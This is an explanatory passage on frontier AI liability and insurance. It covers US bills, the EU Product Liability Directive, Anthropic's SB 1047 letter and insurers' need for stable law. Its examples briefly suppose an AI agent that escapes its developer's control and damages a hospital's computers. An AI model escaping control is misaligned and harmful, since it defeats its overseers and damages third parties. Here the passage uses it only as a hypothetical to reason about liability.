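In early December, Congress was considering three main proposals for frontier AI and had passed none of them, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One was the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that meant liability without proof of carelessness, a hospital suing over computers damaged by an escaped agent would have a much easier case. Liability alone doesn't force a developer to buy insurance, but Weil argued in July that Congress could require insurance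 by amending another of the proposals, the FRONTIER Act.

The European Union doesn't require such insurance either. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory liability insurance for high-risk AI, but the proposal never became law, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate draft law on AI liability. A new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim for injuries from defective products without proving carelessness. It doesn't require producers to buy insurance, and it might not cover a model that escaped before its developer put it on the market.

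In a 2024 letter about a California bill, SB 1047, Anthropic asked lawmakers to rely less on enforcement before harm occurred and to hold developers liable for catastrophes they caused. It suggested that courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. This is close to a negligence rule, so an insurer would have a reason to improve a developer's written plan as well as its actual safety practices.

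Anthropic asked for mandatory checks on AI in November 2026, when it delayed its next training run. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, suggested that Anthropic's position on liability might matter most to insurers. Insurers have good reason to care which liability rule lawmakers choose and whether it lasts. Trout reports that after the American liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers found that insurers need the law to be stable, or at least to change slowly and predictably, before they will sell much cover.
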